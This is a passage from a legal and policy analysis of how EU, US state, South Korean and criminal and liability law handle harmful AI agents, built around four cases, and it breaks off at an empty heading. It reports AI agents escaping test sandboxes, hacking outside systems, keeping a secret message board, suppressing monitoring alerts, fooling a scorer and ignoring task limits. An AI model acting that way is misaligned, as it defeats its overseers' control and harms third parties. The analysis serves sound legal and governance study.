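On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin reports that the requests covered three topics. The first was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen named the other two as "external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Security fits case 4 closely, while monitoring matters more for case 1.

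In Dublin, Virkkunen did not name any companies, but on the same day Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests asking for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

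The press reports do not explain what the voluntary documents lacked. A company that volunteers information can choose what to include, but it can be fined for answering a formal request incompletely.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or January. The Commission could still close any proceedings without a fine.

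Apart from the dispute over whether the Act covers models in testing, the companies have an argument about timing. Their duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine them under Article 101 took effect only on 2 August 2026, after every incident in case 4. EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties, so the companies could argue that the Commission may order improvements but not fine them for earlier conduct. The Commission would have to show that their failures to manage risk continued into August 2026, or that they broke the rules again later. A misleading answer to one of the October requests would be a new infringement and much easier to prove.

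### Case 2: an operator nobody can find

The fraudsters in case 2 break one of the Act's clearest prohibitions, so a national authority would have good legal grounds under Article 79 to order them to stop using the agent. But it does not know who they are, and they may be outside the EU. The group has never sold the agent, so there is nothing to withdraw or recall. An authority that found the group could impose a fine, but if the group counted as a small enterprise, calculating the maximum would mean estimating its income from fraud. Collecting the fine would be even harder if the group were in a country with no duty to help.

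It is unclear which authority should lead the investigation. Victims in Lyon, Milan and Porto might complain to three national authorities, each of which would see only a few similar messages. The authorities have to inform one another when a problem crosses borders, but someone must first notice that the messages came from the same agent. If retraining the model made the group its legal provider, the group would have made both the model and the system, and the case might pass to the AI Office. Which authority is competent could then depend on how the criminals had modified the model, and nobody can examine that until the police seize their computers.

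Authorities therefore have to work through companies they can identify, such as the developer of the original model and the company that rents the group a server.

| | Model provider | Hosting company |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Documentation and answers, with fines for misleading ones | The customer's name, payment details and connection records, usually through the police or a court |
| Inspection | Access to the model, up to the level of the provider's own employees | No evaluation power under the AI Act; police can copy the server under criminal law |
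| Intervention | Better safeguards, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Removing content or closing the account |
| Effect on the fraud | Changes later versions and official downloads, but not the group's copy | Stops the agent until the group rents another server |

The AI Act gives the Commission far more power over the model provider than over the hosting company, but the hosting company has more useful information about this fraud. The developer of an open-weight model does not know who downloaded and retrained it, so the name on a server's rental agreement would help investigators more than the model's source code. If the model poses systemic risk, the AI Office can still test how easily someone can remove its refusals and request stronger safeguards for the next version, which could prevent later frauds.

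Most orders to hosting companies are based on laws other than the AI Act. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, sets conditions for orders to remove illegal content or identify a customer, but the power to issue them must come from another law, which for fraud will usually be criminal procedure law. EU rules on electronic evidence, which took effect in August 2026, let prosecutors order data directly from a service provider in another member state, and the provider must normally supply it within ten days. The Market Surveillance Regulation also lets authorities order restrictions on access to a seller's website if a product presents a serious risk and nothing else works. This would help against a site that sells scam agents, but not against the group in case 2, which only sends messages.

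Sharing the altered model would not necessarily make a hosting platform responsible under the AI Act either. The Act's definition of a distributor covers those who make AI *systems* available, and a file of model parameters is not a system.

A group that uses a foreign host, pays with a stolen card and moves its agent every week could evade all of these measures for some time, and the police would be responsible for catching it.

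### Staff and expertise

The AI Office has few staff for these tasks. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people, roughly one for each company that received a request in August. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, gives a slightly wider count of 40 people working on AI safety. The Hugging Face attack took three outside investigators six days, so a few simultaneous incidents of that size could occupy much of the unit.

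Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments struggle to provide. They also think that occasional checks do not equip regulators to oversee agents or intervene in their actions. Their criticism of occasional checks is persuasive for an attack that lasts a few hours, since even an urgent EU order would arrive after the damage, but less so for a provider's testing practices, which change slowly enough for an evaluation to improve them.

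Members of the European Parliament have made the same point. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs, including the power to recall dangerous models. He thinks it needs political backing, resources and technical expertise from the Commission to act immediately. Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, considers requests for information a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

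In September, a Commission spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). These replies mostly concern the law, so they do not really answer Benifei, who agrees that the powers exist. They also do not address hacking agents that are dangerous but break no rule, where the problem is the law itself.

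The Commission has also been adding expertise. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The panel's members advise for two-year terms, so they can help the AI Office decide what to test but do not replace permanent staff. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* promised more EU capacity to evaluate models, especially for cybersecurity, but that capacity may not be operational until 2027.

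## Laws in US states and South Korea

The European Commission is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, but both companies are based in San Francisco, so California's rules matter to them at least as much as the EU's. According to Fischer and Presta, no US federal law clearly requires a company to report when its agents break out of a test, and current reporting duties come largely from the states. California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the most powerful models. Texas forbids people to build or use AI for certain harmful purposes, and Colorado regulates automated decisions about people. South Korea has one national law with rules for both powerful systems and sensitive uses.

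### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenues, including those of their affiliates, were above $500 million in the previous year.

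A large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing "catastrophic risk", and must then follow it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

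- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The clause on unsupervised conduct comes close to describing an agent with a harmful objective. It depends on what the model does, so nobody has to prove what the user or developer intended. It includes theft by false pretence, which is roughly what the agent in case 2 commits. But if each pensioner lost $20,000, the agent would need more than 50,000 victims for the losses to pass $1 billion, and the state would have to treat all the frauds as a single incident.

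A fraudster who approves every message is supervising the agent, so the supervision condition may also take the fraud outside the clause, even though the victims lose just as much. A court could decide that a criminal's approval is not "meaningful" oversight, but the wording does not settle this.

SB 53 expressly covers models that a company has not released, whereas in the EU the coverage of such models is one of the main disputes. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a model's development and storage. A large developer's framework must address internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of such risks, normally every three months. OpenAI could not avoid these duties by arguing that the models in case 4 were not yet on the market.

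#### Critical safety incidents

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53 recognises four kinds of incident:

- somebody gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or removes them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
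- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm, and it excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The 24-hour limit applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it does not widen what developers must report. A developer that noticed its agent attacking a hospital's network before any patient was hurt might not have to report the attack.

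A large developer that fails to report an incident or follow its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

#### Why the 2026 break-ins probably did not qualify

Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout has clearly met the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, or the nearly identical ones in New York and Illinois. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful supervision and escaped their developer's control, which matches two of the three items in the definition. But the attack injured nobody, and nothing suggests that it caused losses near $1 billion.

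The remaining category is deception, which excludes tests designed to elicit *deception of the developer*. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that seems too broad, because OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability. OpenAI would do better to argue that its agents got out by exploiting an unknown flaw in an internal service that fetches software packages, which is not obviously a deceptive technique. It would be harder to argue that the agents' secret message board was not deceptive, but the state would still have to show that the board demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

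A less well-known incident fits the category better. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If those agents did this deceptively during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. OpenAI could still dispute that the behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely.

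The high threshold was partly a political compromise. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill by state senator Scott Wiener, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. KQED reports that Newsom signed SB 53 after lawmakers softened it to overcome industry opposition. Wiener still considers the law strong but thinks more work is needed. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer, but the review does not cover the definition of an incident.

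#### Case 1 under SB 53

The person who gives an agent a destructive goal has no duties under SB 53, which regulates developers. The model's developer has duties only if it used more than 10^26 operations to train the model, and the model behind ChaosGPT was almost certainly trained with fewer. Today's leading commercial models are more likely to be covered. If they are, their developers have to consider unsupervised cyberattacks in their frameworks, but they do not have to report a user who enters a plan to destroy humanity.

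Suppose the agent destroyed a hospital's patient records because its user told it to, and one patient died as a result. In the EU, the model's provider might have to report the destruction of the records. In California, SB 53 requires a report about a single death or injury only if the developer lost control of the model or somebody tampered with its parameters. An agent that follows its user's instructions is arguably under control, even if the user is malicious. If so, the developer would have to report the attack only if it was part of a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses.

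### New York and Illinois

The 2026 rewrite of the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definitions almost word for word. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The laws differ mainly in how quickly developers must report and who checks them.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
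|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| General reporting limit | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Limit for imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives general reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
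| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The shorter 72-hour deadline is an improvement for incidents that qualify, and the "reasonable belief" standard stops a developer from waiting until its investigation is complete. But the deadline does not apply to events outside the definition, and all three laws probably would not have required anyone to report the Hugging Face attack.

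New York's new office could make more difference over time, since it can issue rules and recommend changes to the law. Large developers must also file a statement with the office that identifies their owners and contact persons. However, the RAISE Act expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for a harm, and in case 1 the developer could most obviously blame the user who wrote the destructive goal.

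Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors must have no financial interest in the developer and can see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Auditors check whether the developer has followed the law's transparency rules and its own framework, not whether its models are safe, so a developer whose framework contains weak measures against harmful agents could pass. The audits should still expose a developer that promises to monitor its agents but doesn't.

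### Texas: the builder's purpose

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, has no compute threshold or minimum number of casualties. Its most relevant provision, section 552.052, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage a person" to commit physical self-harm, harm another person or engage in criminal activity.

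This is closer to a ban on harmful objectives than anything in SB 53, because the aim itself is illegal, even if nobody follows the encouragement. The Texas act also has no general exemption for private use. It applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in the state, so a hobbyist in Houston who would probably have no role under the EU's AI Act could be liable.

However, section 552.052 covers only systems that aim to make *a person* do harm, not agents that do the harm themselves. The ban applies to an agent that tells teenagers to hurt themselves, but not to one that shuts down a power station without involving anybody. The person in case 1 would break the law by telling an agent to recruit saboteurs online, but not simply by telling it to commit the sabotage.

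The result is similar for the fraud in case 2. The pensioners lose their savings, but the agent does not encourage them to injure themselves, harm others or commit crimes. If the group also used the agent to recruit people to launder the money, the provision would cover that part of the operation. It does not cover the break-ins in case 4, both because nobody intended them and because the agents were not trying to influence people.

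#### Discrimination and the proof of intent

Texas law does cover case 3, because section 552.056 prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, which includes race and national origin. A difference in rejection rates is not enough to prove this intent, which would make most cases about discriminatory software hard to prove. In case 3, the secret instruction to reject one ethnic group would be strong evidence of intent if the state could obtain it.

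Obtaining it may be difficult. The act lets the attorney general demand information after receiving a complaint through a consumer website. But it defines a consumer as someone acting in an individual or household context, not an employment one, so a rejected job applicant might not count. Most of what the attorney general can then request is "high-level" description, such as a summary of the system's purpose, which a dishonest company can write to suit itself. To get the agent's actual instructions, the attorney general would have to request them as other documents reasonably necessary for the investigation.

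The attorney general must also give the company 60 days' notice before suing. If the company corrects the violation in that time, documents what it did and changes its internal policies, the state cannot sue under the act. A company could perhaps avoid any penalty by deleting one sentence from its agent's instructions, although it is debatable whether this cures the rejections that have already happened. Penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that cannot be cured, with up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues. Applicants cannot sue under the act, but ordinary discrimination law still applies.

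The Texas act gives developers further protection. A defendant is not liable if another person uses its system in a prohibited way, so the maker of a general-purpose agent would not be responsible for a customer's harmful goal. The state also cannot collect a penalty for a system that nobody has deployed. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) describes the act as combining bans on only a few intentional harms with wider powers to investigate.

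A law based on purpose suits agents better than it suits most software, because an agent's purpose is often written in plain language. A prosecutor who finds that text may need little other evidence.

### High-risk rules in Colorado and South Korea

#### Colorado

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on "high-risk" AI systems in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026; the original law was due to begin on 30 June (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026) that the original had been "pretty aggressive". The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

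Colorado's replacement law drops the high-risk category and covers automated technology that materially influences "consequential decisions" about people. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists the main areas as employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services. The law does not cover an agent that hacks into a server, because hacking is not a decision about a person's access to something like a job or loan.

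The recruitment agent in case 3 is covered because it decides which applicants proceed. The 2024 act would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the duty most relevant to this case, but DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the new law removes it. The new law focuses on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

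These duties help an applicant whom an agent rejected by mistake. They are less useful against a company that meant to reject the applicant, because the person who reviews the decision may work for whoever wrote the secret instruction. The records may help more, because a lawyer in a discrimination case could ask for them and compare how the agent treated many applicants.

#### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it has separate duties for sensitive uses and for the most powerful AI. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in the country, and large foreign companies must appoint a local representative.

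"High-impact" AI systems are those that may significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights and that operate in certain areas, including energy, drinking water, health care, transport, loan assessment and recruitment. Businesses that provide them must have a risk management plan, explain the system's results and main criteria as far as technically possible, protect users, have people manage and oversee the system, and keep records of these measures.

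South Korea's safety duties for powerful AI apply only above a compute threshold, which the government set in an enforcement decree at 10^26 operations, the same number as in California. A system must also meet further conditions. Companies whose systems qualify must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and maintain a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. There is no minimum of 50 casualties, so in principle a company has to consider an agent that carries out smaller attacks. But the threshold would exclude many models that can already carry out fraud.

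The agent in case 3 is high-impact because recruitment is on the list, but it is less clear whether the discriminating company has any duties. The Korean act regulates businesses that develop AI or use it to provide products and services to others. A company that buys a recruitment agent for its own personnel department looks more like a "user". If so, the seller would have to arrange human oversight, but the customer who added the secret instruction would have no equivalent duty. Under the EU's AI Act, that customer is a deployer and has to supervise the agent.

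Enforcement is also much lighter than in the EU. The Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate and order a business to stop or correct a violation. It can impose an administrative fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for ignoring such an order, failing to tell users about AI where the law requires it, or failing to appoint a local representative. A provider that neglects human oversight therefore risks a fine only if it disobeys an order. For a large company, an order to stop using the system would matter far more than the fine. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

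### California's suit against OpenAI

California has acted on the break-ins despite the narrow definitions in SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

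California's suit against OpenAI alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, 2026). Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) also reports an accusation that the company stonewalled state investigations. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

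According to Boone, Bonta's two main legal arguments are that OpenAI's conduct is a "public nuisance" because it could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public, and that the company's promises about safety and security were deceptive. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

In California, the old and flexible doctrine of public nuisance covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people. It doesn't require a harmful objective or 50 casualties, so it suits case 4 much better than SB 53 does. There is some precedent for using it against a whole line of business. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes knowing it was dangerous.

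But lead paint was in many homes, while the agents broke into the systems of identifiable organisations, which could bring their own claims. OpenAI can argue that these are private harms and that the danger to the wider public is speculative. The state's best answer is that the agents repeatedly reached systems nobody had chosen as targets, so the next system could belong to a hospital or an electricity company. The number of escapes therefore matters a great deal, even if most did little damage.

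The claim of deception is narrower and may be easier to prove. It requires comparing OpenAI's public statements with what the company knew at the time, and internal documents could settle much of that. But the same claim could not be used against a company that was equally careless and made no promises.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for detecting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Anthropic and Google have disclosed similar incidents. That other labs face the same problem is a weak legal defence, because a shared problem can still be a nuisance, but it could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable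 by industry standards.

SB 53 expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so it does not bar the suit. A company can therefore meet every requirement for frontier developers and still have to defend its testing in court. The drawback is that such a suit can take years, and companies have no clear rule to follow until it ends.

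## Criminal law, liability and proposals for direct rules

Most of the law that applies to harmful agents, including public nuisance, predates them. Computer-crime law punishes people who break into systems on purpose, and liability law can compensate victims even if nobody meant to harm them. Both leave gaps, which several scholars and members of Congress want to close with rules written for agents.

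### Computer crime and intent

The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires almost all member states to make attacks on computers a crime. The main US equivalent is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Under both laws, a conviction depends on a person's intent.

| Conduct | EU directive | CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a system | Intentional access without right, by getting past a security measure (Article 3) | Intentional access without authorisation that obtains information |
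| Damaging data or disrupting a system | Intentional damage or serious disruption (Articles 4 and 5) | Intentional damage, or any damage that follows intentional unauthorised access |
| Making or supplying hacking tools | Intention that somebody use the tool for one of the directive's offences (Article 7) | No general offence, but a ban on trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud |

The CFAA punishes reckless damage only when it follows intentional unauthorised access. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that federal prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. The EU directive similarly excludes people who did not know they lacked permission.

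#### When a person chose the harm

Using an agent does not protect a hacker from prosecution. In August 2026, a US federal appeals court ruled on Amazon's attempt to keep a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity off its website. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court calling the agent "a tool, not a person". The court concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) because Perplexity's users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

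On this reasoning, a person who tells an agent to break into a hospital's network commits the break-in, and the company that sold the agent probably does not. But the court limited its decision to the facts of the case. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman writes that the decision invites courts to look more closely at what agent providers do for their users. A provider that runs the whole agent on its own servers might therefore get a different result.

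The person in case 1 may not have committed a crime yet. The directive requires member states to punish attempts to damage data or disrupt systems, but under criminal law an act normally counts as an attempt only if it goes beyond preparation. An agent that searches for bombs and posts two tweets has probably not gone that far.

Article 7 applies earlier, because it punishes making a hacking tool even if nobody has used it. The tool must be a computer program "designed or adapted primarily" for one of the directive's offences, which fits an agent built for hacking. This definition fits a general-purpose agent with one harmful sentence in its instructions less well, because the program is the same one everyone else uses. A prosecutor could argue that the sentence adapts the program, but a court might answer that a goal written in plain English is not part of a program.

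Hacking law hardly matters in case 2, since the pensioners send the money themselves. Ordinary fraud law covers the group, and its instructions to the agent would be strong evidence of intent, but the police first have to find the group. For hacking offences, the directive requires each member state to have a contact point that can indicate within eight hours whether it will answer an urgent request from another. That is fast for international police work, but it does not help if the group's server is in a country that does not cooperate.

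#### When nobody chose the harm

In case 4, the companies have identified themselves, but nobody seems to have wanted the agents to attack outsiders. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face break-in would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Unlike an employee, however, an agent cannot have criminal intent under current law, so a prosecutor lacks that element.

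Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the US Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some legal experts expect any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden.

Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) discusses a possible precedent, the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he expected and disabled a large part of the early internet. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and an appeals court upheld the conviction because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage. The precedent is weaker against OpenAI, because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had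 tried to keep its agents inside a test.

Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know what its agents might do. Ryan Calo, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, agrees that foreseeability should now be easier to prove but doubts that a criminal case would succeed. A company that knows agents sometimes escape is reckless if it repeats a badly isolated test, but the CFAA does not punish reckless access. Kajunju's argument is therefore more useful in a civil case.

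The answer could differ in parts of Europe, because the directive does not define "intentionally". German criminal law, for example, generally treats people as acting intentionally if they recognise that a result is possible and accept it. A prosecutor there could try to show that a manager foresaw attacks on outside systems and went ahead anyway. A manager who trusted the safeguards would only have been careless, and the directive does not require countries to punish carelessness.

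Prosecuting the company itself does not avoid the problem. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* points out that corporate criminal liability in the US depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. Article 10 of the EU directive is a little broader, covering a company whose poor supervision allowed "a person under its authority" to commit an offence for the company's benefit. This would describe OpenAI's position fairly well if the agent counted as a person. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* suggests that UK law may also have a gap, and raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should be an offence.

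### Compensation for victims

Civil liability does not normally require criminal intent, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) does not even require carelessness. Under the directive, a manufacturer must pay if its product is defective and causes certain kinds of damage. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026.

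A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after release. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. If a household agent with the goal of cutting the heating bill disabled a safety device and caused a fire, the manufacturer could not avoid liability by showing that nobody told the agent to disable the device.

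Deliberate misuse is harder to fit within foreseeable use. Recital 31 extends foreseeable use to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and its examples are distracted workers and children. A victim in case 1 would have to argue that an agent is defective if a single sentence can make it destructive. That argument is plausible for a model that refuses nothing, since refusal training is now standard, but a product such as a kitchen knife is not defective merely because someone can use it to hurt people.

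#### The manufacturer's defences

A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, or that the defect probably did not exist at that time. The second defence fails if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates under the manufacturer's control. A company that changes its agent's behaviour through an update therefore remains responsible for the result.

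The manufacturer can also argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence may appeal to agent developers, who often cannot predict what their products will do. But it depends on what was knowable, not on what the company knew. After the break-ins of 2026, it is hard to argue that nobody could have known that agents might attack outside systems. Member states may also exclude this defence.

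A hijacker's involvement does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim if the agent was also defective. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, such as an agent's logs, and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. They must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, so a breach of the AI Act could help a victim win compensation.

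#### Losses outside the directive

None of this helps most victims in the four cases. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data not used professionally. The pensioners' loss of their savings is purely economic and the job applicants suffer discrimination, and under recital 24 neither is enough by itself for a claim. Hugging Face cannot claim because only individuals can, and it was attacked mostly by models that OpenAI had not released. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may protect the developers of the agent program in case 1.

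The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It covered national-law claims against people or companies at fault, so it could have helped with losses outside the product rules. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement.

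The withdrawal matters most for businesses like Hugging Face, which must now prove fault and causation under whichever national law applies. It matters less in case 3, because EU discrimination law does not require applicants to prove intent. Once they establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none.

In the US, victims of a CFAA violation can sue the violator, but the statute bars claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. A victim of a badly contained agent would need to rely on state tort law, the general law on compensation for wrongs. Another proposal from Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products so that victims could bring product liability claims, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office.

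### Rules written for agents

The main proposals apply at different points, from the decision to build an agent to the moment it acts.

#### Objective standards of conduct

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI has no intentions, the law should judge its conduct by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies that design and use it responsible. A company should not owe a lower duty of care because it has replaced a human with a program. This makes Ohm's comparison a legal rule, and it suits case 4 well because a human security tester who attacked an unrelated company would plainly have failed to take reasonable care.

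Reasonable care is hard to define when the technology changes every few months. Courts often look at industry practice, but several leading companies had similar break-ins, so the usual practice may itself have been careless. Detailed standards could help. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) describes a House bill that would create security standards for companies.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to apply a similar idea to criminal law. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that their bill would make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions. An operator would be liable if it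 knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.

The bill would close the gap in case 4, but "should have known" is a negligence standard, and prison is a severe penalty for a mistake about safeguards. Every developer of a leading model now knows that its model can hack, so a conviction would depend almost entirely on what a jury considered reasonable. The standard makes more sense for compensation and fines. Before the bill appeared, Hawley had spoken of liability for reckless design and deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness would be a fairer test for criminal penalties.

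#### A limit on capable long-term planners

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), published in *Science* by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues, makes the most restrictive proposal. It argues that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", and that governments should control the resources needed to build them. These agents choose plans by how well they expect each one to serve a goal over a long period. A sufficiently capable agent could secure its goal more reliably by stopping people from interfering with it. Testing may not reveal this danger, because an agent that recognises a test can behave well until it is over, and a test that gives the agent a real chance to escape is itself dangerous.

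This would not prevent cases 1 to 3, which need no exceptional ability. Case 4 supports part of the reasoning, since the agents tried to fool their scorer and some ignored the limits of their task. But they worked for hours or days on narrow goals, and nobody has shown that they had lasting control of anything as a goal.

The proposal's main weakness is that its limit would be hard to set. Companies are competing to build agents that work independently for longer, and the same planning ability that could make an agent dangerous also lets it finish a large software project. A strict limit would ban some of the industry's most valuable products, while a loose one might take effect too late. Countries would also have to agree on the limit, or development could move to places without it.

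#### Identifiers and logs

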